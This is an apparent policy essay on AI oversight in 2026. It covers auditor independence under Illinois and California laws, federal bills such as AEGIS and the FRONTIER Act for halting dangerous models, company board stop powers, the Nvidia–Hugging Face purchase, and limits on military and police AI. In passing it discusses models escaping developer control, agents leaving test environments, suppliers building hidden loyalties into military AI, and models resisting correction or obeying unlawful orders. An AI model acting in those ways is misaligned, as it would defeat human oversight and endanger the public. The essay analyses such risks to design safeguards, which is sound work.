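| Sarbanes-Oxley (company accounts) | Yes | Independent directors | The company | Limits on other services, partner rotation, one-year cooling-off |
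| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer, regardless of results | Neither may have a financial interest in the other |
| California AB 1405 | No | The state keeps a register from 2029 | Reasonable pay allowed | No auditing one's own work; a 12-month bar on some former staff |
| California SB 813 | No | The state designates qualified organisations | Market rates, regardless of results | No dependence on the developer's management |
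| White House accord | Only as a voluntary promise | The company | No rule | Reports go to independent directors |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department | The developer may, regardless of results | Not reported |

Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York rely on what developers publish about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work.

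The auditor, however, checks whether the developer has complied with the Illinois law, which mainly requires the developer to write a safety plan and follow it. The developer decides in that plan which capabilities count as dangerous. Even a fully independent auditor could therefore certify that a company had followed a very lax plan. An accountant, by contrast, measures profits by rules that the client did not write.

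The text published by the Illinois General Assembly gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer may require them to read it on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer then has 30 days to publish the audit report. It chooses what to redact but must justify its choices, and the state also gets a redacted copy. Some secrecy is sensible because a full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, but the company under review should not be the only one to decide what the public may read about it.

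A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later violations. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

California has taken nearly the opposite approach, regulating auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the stricter one. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not evaluate systems that it helped to design. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked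 for the developer and had real responsibility for what is being audited.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final text only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. The earlier rule was better, because an auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at the developer has a reason to be lenient, and under the final text she can apply the day after she signs her report.

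The other law, SB 813, requires a state agency to designate *independent verification organisations* that have shown they can assess AI risks. It does not require anyone to use them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A developer sued over harm can cite an audit by one of these organisations, but the court need not treat it as conclusive. The organisations must report changes in their funding every year, and the agency must have procedures for suspending those with conflicts that impair their independence.

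At the federal level, developers have only promised to accept outside checks. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they undertook to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to have a committee of independent directors receive the reports. The committee resembles the audit committee under Sarbanes-Oxley, but the accord does not give it that committee's most important power, which is to choose the auditor and set the fee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves, which fits Trump's term "self-policing", reported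 in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Why a fixed fee is not enough

Illinois, SB 813 and Anthropic's draft all let developers pay the checker as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a checker that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $5 million a year, whatever the evaluator finds, and the evaluator hopes to keep the work for four more years. That future work is worth $20 million to it. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%, the report costs the evaluator

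(40% − 10%) × $20 million = $6 million

in expected fees, which is more than this year's payment. (The figures are invented.) Nobody has broken the rule, because this year's $5 million is safe either way. The Illinois ban on financial interests would probably not help, if a court read it to mean shares or loans rather than the hope of repeat business.

Removing this financial incentive entirely would not remove all of the bias. In laboratory experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers paid a flat fee still favoured the side they were advising. An evaluator who thinks of the developer as her client may do the same.

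### Evaluators' money and former colleagues

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. The criticism sometimes made that labs pay the organisations that test them is therefore too simple in METR's case. METR depends more on the access than on the credits, since an evaluator that annoys a developer might not see its next model. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Such ties are common in a field so young, and although they do not show that her results are wrong, they are a reason to ask whether a former employee still holds shares.

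The money did matter in the case of Epoch AI, a research institute. In December 2024 OpenAI announced an impressive score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch had built. It became widely known only afterward that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, which even some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known. Epoch said its contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier and admitted that it should have insisted on being more open. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept some back so that it could check the results, but a reader who saw only the score could not have known that these safeguards were needed.

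In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed closer inspection. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These *embedded evaluators* could watch training and ask questions over lunch instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release. An evaluator with that access could have seen the strange traffic in May.

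Access is much less useful to the public if the company can veto what the evaluator publishes. A serious commitment would be a published contract that names the evaluators and states when they start, who pays them, what they may see, and whether they can report findings the company dislikes. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly suggest that promises about control should come with a named person, a date and a number that others can measure. They also want outside checkers to be neither paid by the company nor answerable to it, even if they work in its building. In October they wrote that an outsider at most laboratories could still only ask, warn or publish.

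American supervisors have long stationed publicly paid examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what had gone wrong, and he described examiners who deferred to the banks they supervised. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 after concluding that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors had pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed denied firing her for this, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right. Beim's findings alone suggest that inspectors stationed inside AI developers need rotation at least as much as outside auditors do.

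### Officials who own AI companies

Government employees could do the testing instead. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft House bill that would write CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, into law. Its director would oversee evaluations of American and foreign AI systems. Evaluators on a public salary don't depend on developers for business, but the officials who set policy may have investments of their own.

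David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and kept his role at his firm, Craft Ventures. Section 208 applied to him, so he needed permission to work on matters that affected his holdings. The White House gave him two written waivers, one for digital assets and one for AI. According to the first, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of digital-asset investments, at least $85 million of which was his. The AI waiver was similarly based on sales he had made or begun, and on the judgment that his remaining holdings were too small to be likely to affect his work. In November 2025 the *New York Times* found that at least 449 of his remaining technology investments had ties to AI.

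His defenders have a reasonable case. He sold a great deal, he used the procedure Congress wrote for this purpose, and the waivers were public. His spokeswoman said government service had cost him money. A president who wants an adviser who understands the AI business will find few candidates who have never invested in it.

The case against the waivers is that outsiders could not check the judgment behind them. Sacks's public filings did not give the value of the stakes he kept or the dates he sold the others. Many small holdings can also add up to a large interest in the same decision. If someone had 400 stakes worth $25,000 each, and a decision raised the value of AI companies by 10%, he would gain $1 million although no single stake looked important. (Again, these figures are invented, not an estimate of Sacks's wealth.) And the person who grants a White House waiver works for the president,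 who wants the adviser's help.

None of this shows that Sacks gave bad advice, and section 208 does not require proof that he did. With very little trouble, he could have published a list of his remaining holdings, with rough values and dates of sale, which would have answered or confirmed much of the criticism.

### Companies that write the law

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had privately shown members of Congress a draft bill on AI safety. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each large developer and its models. They would have 72 hours after an assessment to report any imminent risk of the few kinds the bill lists. The bill goes further than the framework Anthropic published in June, which Quartz (2026) describes as asking for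 "at least one qualified independent evaluator" to review a developer's test results.

The bill would apply to Anthropic, so the company has an interest in every clause. Some clauses would cost it money, but others are convenient for it. One would bar every federal body except the Commerce Department from seeking to halt a model, and Anthropic proposed this only months after the federal government made it suspend two of its own. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those might include the Illinois law that has just made an audit compulsory.

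That is not a good reason to dismiss the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. Anthropic has also taken positions that its competitors dislike. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the company disagreed with other technology companies over a proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

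Companies know things that legislators need to know, and nobody can stop them from suggesting wording for a bill. But the public ought to know who wrote it. California discloses this in one line of its official bill analyses. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which covers an early version of the bill, lists the bill's source as Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI. Congress has no equivalent, and the public learned of Anthropic's draft because three people talked to a reporter.

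Companies that sell audits have interests too. BABL AI, which audits AI systems, testified in favour of AB 1405. A register of auditors could bring respectable auditors more business and keep out competitors. SB 813 tries to balance such interests by inviting engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts, to help set the criteria. Rivals will notice a rule written to favour one of them, but they have little reason to object to a rule that is too easy for all of them.

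### Do only insiders know enough?

The best objection to requiring strictly independent auditors is that hardly anyone understands frontier models except the people who build them. An auditor who has never trained a large model may not know where to look for problems, and a rule that excludes everyone with a connection to a lab might leave only auditors whom the labs could mislead.

There is much truth in this. Illinois law reflects it by requiring auditors to have worked with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and most of those people gained that expertise by working for a developer or with one. California's bar on former staff is narrow for the same reason. It covers one developer, one subject and one year, so someone who left OpenAI last month could audit Google now.

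Only an insider can explain how a model was trained, but someone else can judge whether the explanation is good enough. An AI auditor can interview the engineers who built a safeguard without letting them write the conclusion. Insiders can also volunteer what they know. The Illinois law forbids developers to punish employees who tell the state about a serious danger, which gives outsiders access to some inside knowledge that no contract would provide.

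Expertise alone is also not much protection. OpenAI's engineers were presumably as skilled as any auditor it could have hired, yet for two months they did not recognise what the traffic meant.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

In a trial in Gujarat, pollution audits became much more honest after factories stopped choosing and paying their own auditors, which suggests a better arrangement than a fixed fee. AI audits might improve less, because it is much harder to measure whether a model can help build a weapon than to measure smoke from a chimney. But the reason for the change applies to AI audits too, since an auditor has no need to please a company that can't hire or drop it.

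Illinois already charges each large developer a share of what it costs the state to administer the law, but these *pooled fees* do not cover the audits. The legislature could add the auditors' bills to the pool and have the agency assign an auditor to each developer. The evaluator in the earlier example would then no longer have a $6 million incentive to be lenient, because a critical report would not affect its next assignment.

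Letting officials choose the auditor is also risky, because an administration that disliked a company could send it a hostile one. This worry is plausible after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A random draw from a list of qualified auditors would prevent this, as long as those officials could not remove names from the list at will. The draw would also have to exclude auditors who had recently worked for the developer or helped build its safeguards.

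If only a handful of organisations are qualified, a developer might get the same evaluators every other year, and each time it would have to show its trade secrets to people who had just seen a rival's. Both problems would shrink if steady income from a pooled fund persuaded more people to become evaluators. A one-year cooling-off period for anyone moving between a lab and an evaluator, in either direction, would make recruiting harder, since some engineers will not take an auditing job that delays their return to a lab. The fund could pay evaluators more to compensate. If six developers split the cost equally, an extra $200,000 a year for each of 100 evaluators would cost each developer about $3.3 million a year.

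## How could power over advanced AI be divided before it is abused?

An independent evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous does little good if nobody outside the company can act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the powers to build, check and stop advanced AI. Companies build the models and decide when to release them. Evaluators can examine the models and warn about them. Investors could make risky projects more expensive but mostly reward speed, and each government can regulate only within its own borders. No structure connects these powers, and as far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can see, no developer has said which outsider could stop it.

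This is a separation of powers without checks and balances. An evaluator who can't halt a release has little power over the company, much as Virginia's judges had little power over the legislature that paid them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore give supervisors inside each company a *stop power*, the authority to halt any action on a short, published list. The list might include starting a training run above a certain size and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The chief executive could not dismiss whoever held this power.

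They would start with a contract and leave legislation for later. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined its members and expelled those that failed. But a supervisor has to be willing to act. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

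Power over AI could be divided in at least four places: the law on stopping models, company boards, the market, and the government's own use of AI.

### Who may stop a dangerous model?

The American government has already stopped access to a frontier developer's models without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Officials can impose them without asking a judge, and American law exempts most of these decisions from ordinary court review.

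Such a power lets an administration act quickly, whether to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon or to hurt a company it dislikes. The suspension came less than four months after Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. The timing doesn't show that the quarrel led to the suspension, but outsiders can't easily rule that out.

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would make it much harder for the government to block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, CNA reports, and no other federal body could suspend a model.

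The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, uses the same figures but lets the Commerce Secretary order a stop directly. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

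Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have worked on a third proposal with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a draft under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable care and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering giving courts a role in blocking unsafe models.

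| Proposal | What triggers a stop | Who decides | How long it lasts | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | Not reported | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A "present or impending" risk on the same scale | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Overrides some |
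| Senate draft (September) | Not settled | Commerce, perhaps with a court | Not settled | Would override some |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | The Homeland Security Department | Not reported | Not reported |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Failure to take part in federal testing | The rule itself, which the Energy Department administers | Until the developer complies | Not reported |

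### How near does the harm have to be?

The word "imminent" could matter more than either figure. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills 10,000 people within three years, and another has a 90% chance of causing an accident that kills 60 people next week. The expected number of deaths is 500 for the first model and 54 for the second. If "imminent" means nearly certain to happen very soon, the government could stop only the second model.

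The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Read literally, this requires only the *risk* to be present or impending. The harm could still be years away, so the government could stop the first model too. A cautious court might read the definition more narrowly, since drafters rarely call something an emergency if it can wait three years. Congress could remove the doubt by saying how likely and how close the harm has to be.

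A trigger that requires near-certain harm loses much of the advantage of acting early. Someone has to predict the harm, as under Italy's damage test for ministers, whereas section 208 relies on facts a colleague can check. For AI, comparable facts would be the size of a training run, a missing test or an agent's escape from its test environment.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to such a rule. The bill, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a federal testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government would need to show only that a developer had skipped the programme. But the rule would delay harmless models. It would also require developers to hand over code and weights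 on request, leaving the Energy Department with secrets that rivals and foreign spies would want.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the bill requires companies to report small incidents but lets the government act only on large ones. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but the Secretary could suspend the model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), which otherwise supports the bill, also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

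There is a good argument for keeping the standard of proof high, because a suspension could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, along with researchers who are using it to find its faults. The FRONTIER Act reduces this harm by allowing partial orders, which might forbid only one use or one group of users. But it makes less sense to require as much proof for such a mild order as for a complete shutdown. A legislature could let officials restrict an escaped agent's internet access for a week on modest evidence and still require strong evidence before they withdraw a whole model.

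### One department and one court

Anthropic says its bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The bill's thresholds already appear in California law, which defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as the text on Counsel Stack shows. But California uses the definition mainly to decide which dangers developers must plan for and report, and it does not require the risk to be imminent.

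Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from a hostile official, which Anthropic can reasonably want after the events of 2026, but it would also make necessary stops less likely. Suppose Commerce and the court would each want to stop 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If their judgments are independent and both have to agree, the government would stop 64% of the dangerous models and 1% of the harmless ones. If either could order a stop alone, those figures would rise to 96% and 19%.

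As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act alone at first, which saves time in an emergency, but the order soon expires and a court can review it. This seems better than making the government win a case before it can act, because a mistaken suspension of a few weeks is usually easier to undo than the release of a weapon design.

Neither bill offers much protection if the Commerce Secretary doesn't want to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours. State attorneys general can join the scheme and sue a developer that ignores the evaluation rules. But only the Secretary can issue an emergency order. The President can fire the Secretary at will, and President Trump has called demands for a slowdown "negative forces".

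The department also faces concerns about conflicts of interest. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The allegation is unproven, and the department says it followed proper procedure when it investigated one of Nvidia's large customers. But both bills would let this one office decide whether anyone may even begin the process of stopping a model. Letting a licensed evaluator ask the judge directly would remove that bottleneck, and the judge could still reject a weak case.

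Overriding state laws would concentrate control further. AEGIS would replace state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today. If states keep their own rules, they can act when the federal government doesn't, and a developer that has persuaded one federal office would still have to satisfy Illinois. Companies do have a fair complaint about following fifty sets of rules. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups also insisted that the government set the safety standards, because companies could not be trusted to write their own.

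Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called AEGIS weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since been rewriting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that her 19 November version would leave more protective state laws in place. Lau and colleagues add that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes by the end of November.

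AEGIS is still an early private draft, according to Baker Botts. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections and take over in January 2027. There may be some Republican support too, since Cruz told WFTV that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

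On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no consensus on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. Some members of Congress want much more than a stop power. Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

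Trump has suggested that existing law is enough. If he vetoes a bill, Democrats can't override him alone, since an override takes two-thirds of each chamber and they will have only 56 of the 100 senators. Other powers to stop an AI may not help. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July, would move the power to Homeland Security, whose secretary also answers to the President (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

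### Can a company's own board say no?

A board can act much faster than Congress and see far more of what the company is doing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some power over the business to people who do not have an ordinary shareholder's financial interest in it.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received only about a quarter of the shares, but it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation's safety committee can order the company to halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

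OpenAI does have a stop power on paper. Its weakness is that when the arrangement began, nearly the same people, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the boards of both the company and the Foundation. A director who approves a release as a member of the company's board is unlikely to oppose it as a member of the Foundation's. The agreement partly deals with this by keeping the head of the safety committee off the company's board.

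The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company, but they have the right to choose a majority of its directors. The Trust can't halt a model itself, so it has to appoint directors who are willing to do so, or replace those who aren't. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That protects the company from foolish trustees, but it also lets shareholders remove a restraint that is supposed to apply to them.

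Neither body is publicly known to have overruled management on the release of a model. OpenAI's earlier non-profit board went further on 17 November 2023 and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

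The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss him. They lost because the company would have been worth little without its staff, who stood to gain from its growth. A narrower decision, such as delaying one model by a month, might have survived because few employees would resign over it. Explaining the dismissal would also have helped. The directors gave the public almost no reasons, so employees had little to weigh against the risk to their jobs and shares.

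According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after a scandal over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board had reportedly been preparing to remove him, and on 17 November it said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. A board that yields to outside pressure over who runs the company may also yield over which models to release.

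Financial commitments make refusal harder still. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. If the Trust's directors delayed a model for six months, the company would still have to meet those commitments, and its new shareholders would want an explanation for the delay.

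Internal stop powers are still worth having because they need few resources and can block a dangerous release that no outsider knows about. But someone who captured the OpenAI Foundation's board could replace every director of the company, so the Foundation is a single point of control. State attorneys general supervise it as a charity, which gives some protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop power as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. A company could test its stop power in a drill observed by outsiders, and publish how often a challenge changed a decision.

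### Competition law and the purchase of Hugging Face

Competition law could prevent one company from controlling AI, but it does not generally forbid a company from being dominant. In the United States, a monopolist breaks the law only if it gained or kept its position by excluding rivals, rather than by selling something better or being lucky. The European Union prohibits the *abuse* of a dominant position. Both are harm rules, and enforcing them is slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide the remedies until September 2025. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time.

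Other rules act earlier, including merger control and an American law of 1914 that forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. Nobody has to show that the person passed on a secret or persuaded either company to compete less hard. In 2009, Google's chief executive left Apple's board after the two companies began competing over phones, while the Federal Trade Commission was looking into the overlap between their boards.

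The ban on shared directors does not always cover looser ties. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, a role the statute does not mention. It gave up the position in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership. A company can also gain influence over a rival without sending anyone to its board, by supplying the rival's computers or buying a large share of its profits.

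The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies with enough revenue and users. Gatekeepers must also tell the European Commission before they buy other digital businesses, including small ones that merger law might miss. The Act, as adopted in 2022, covers listed services such as search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but the list has no separate category for AI models. A developer that sells access to its model mainly to other businesses might therefore fall outside the Act for years.

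In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open models and makes widely used software for running them. The two companies hardly compete, so the deal would add little to Nvidia's share of any market.

Nvidia could use the site against rival chipmakers. Hugging Face's software also works on chips from companies such as AMD, and Nvidia could let that support fall behind. It could also rank its own models first or study which rivals' chips were gaining users. These abuses would be very hard to prove. If an update for AMD's chips came out three months late, the cause might be sabotage or a shortage of engineers. The trustee's request for a new lease in *Keech v Sandford* raised the same problem of proof.

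Nvidia has promised to leave Hugging Face open. Even if the promise is sincere, Nvidia could later change its mind, so on Pettit's account its rivals would still depend on its goodwill. Merger authorities could go further and require Nvidia to support rival chips equally and to keep Hugging Face's data on customers away from its own sales staff, with an outside monitor to check compliance. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, it promised to keep licensing those designs openly. The Federal Trade Commission still sued in 2021 to stop the $40 billion purchase, and Nvidia abandoned it in February 2022.

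The case against Nvidia buying Hugging Face is weaker than the case against it buying Arm. Chipmakers can't easily replace a chip design they have built their products on, while anyone can copy an open model to another website. Nvidia also has a reason to keep the site popular, because people who run open models buy chips. And Hugging Face might do more with Nvidia's money than without it. Enforceable conditions seem more sensible than a ban, at least while users can leave.

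Even strict merger control would not stop a developer from growing on its own and keeping its best model for itself. More competition can also make it harder for developers to slow down together if that becomes necessary. The government could also use merger control for its own ends. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the commissioners who decide whether to challenge a merger. A president who wanted a favour from a chipmaker could hold up its acquisition of another company until it agreed.

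### Who may change what government AI refuses?

Powers to order AI companies to stop would leave a large gap around the government's own use of AI, where the argument about coups is strongest. The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary is also unlikely to shut down robots that the President controls.

Davidson and colleagues, of the research organisation Forethought, therefore want limits on how governments use AI in their armies, police forces and surveillance agencies. The number of people available to read letters and listen to calls used to limit surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of some 16 million. If AI can do that work, the law has to limit surveillance instead.

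The EU's AI Act already divides power over one police tool, live facial recognition in public places. Police may use it only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and a judge or an independent authority normally has to approve it first. This prevents a government from quietly identifying everyone at a protest. Waiting for approval can delay the search for a missing child, so in urgent cases police may start at once and ask for approval within 24 hours. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, where secrecy makes abuse hardest to detect.

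Davidson and colleagues recommend that the armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty built in by one company could not spread through the whole army. Suppose each supplier has an independent 2% chance of having built in such a loyalty. With one supplier, the army's risk is 2%. With three, if a coup needs at least two of them, the risk falls to about 0.12%. But the chance that at least one of the three is disloyal rises to almost 6%, which matters if a single disloyal system could do serious damage, for example by leaking battle plans. The suppliers may also share a weakness if they train on the same data or copy one another's methods.

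Having several suppliers also makes any one company's refusal less effective, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Having several therefore protects the state from its suppliers better than it protects the public from abuses by the state. The public would benefit only if every supplier's models refused the same abuses.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and that governments should be especially careful to use only such agents for tasks in which they could abuse people's rights. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys its user even when that means breaking the law.

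Much would depend on who interprets the law. Government lawyers can usually find an argument for what their leaders want to do. In 2002 the Justice Department advised that interrogators could legally use methods such as waterboarding, and it withdrew the main opinion two years later. A model trained to accept the executive's reading of the law would have accepted that advice until then. A model trained to follow its developer's reading would give a private company a say over military operations, which was the Pentagon's complaint.

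At present, developers write most of these refusals. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the company can rewrite the constitution, and says it doesn't cover some of its specialised models. Microsoft has published a draft code for its models and invited public comment. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the code forbids the models from resisting correction or shutdown, expanding their tasks without permission, or hiding their reasoning from human auditors.

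These rules can conflict. A model that never resists correction is safer if its training has gone wrong, because people can fix it. But it also won't resist someone who retrains it to obey unlawful orders. If an army of robots refuses to fire on a crowd, a general could order a technician to install a new version that obeys. The model's refusals are therefore only as secure as the company's procedures for changing it, or the government's procedures if the government has its own copy.

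Legislators could also divide control over which orders military and police AI models refuse. If one office wrote the rules, tested the models and approved every change, it would be a valuable target for anyone planning a coup. Instead, a statute could list the orders that all of these models must refuse, including orders to arrest legislators or block an election. The developer would train the models, and an independent evaluator would test whether they obeyed the statute. No one could install a changed version until both the evaluator and an official outside the chain of command had approved it, and a legislative committee that included the opposition would have to be notified.

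These safeguards would slow down urgent repairs, and some refusals would be wrong. If an army's systems received 100,000 lawful orders a day and wrongly refused one in a thousand, they would refuse 100 a day, some of them in battle. Letting a commander override any refusal would allow those orders through but remove the protection against unlawful ones. A better rule would send a refused order to a human officer, who could carry it out with her own unit and answer for it in court. She would often be slower than a machine, but a ruler with an unlawful order would again have to find enough people willing to obey it.
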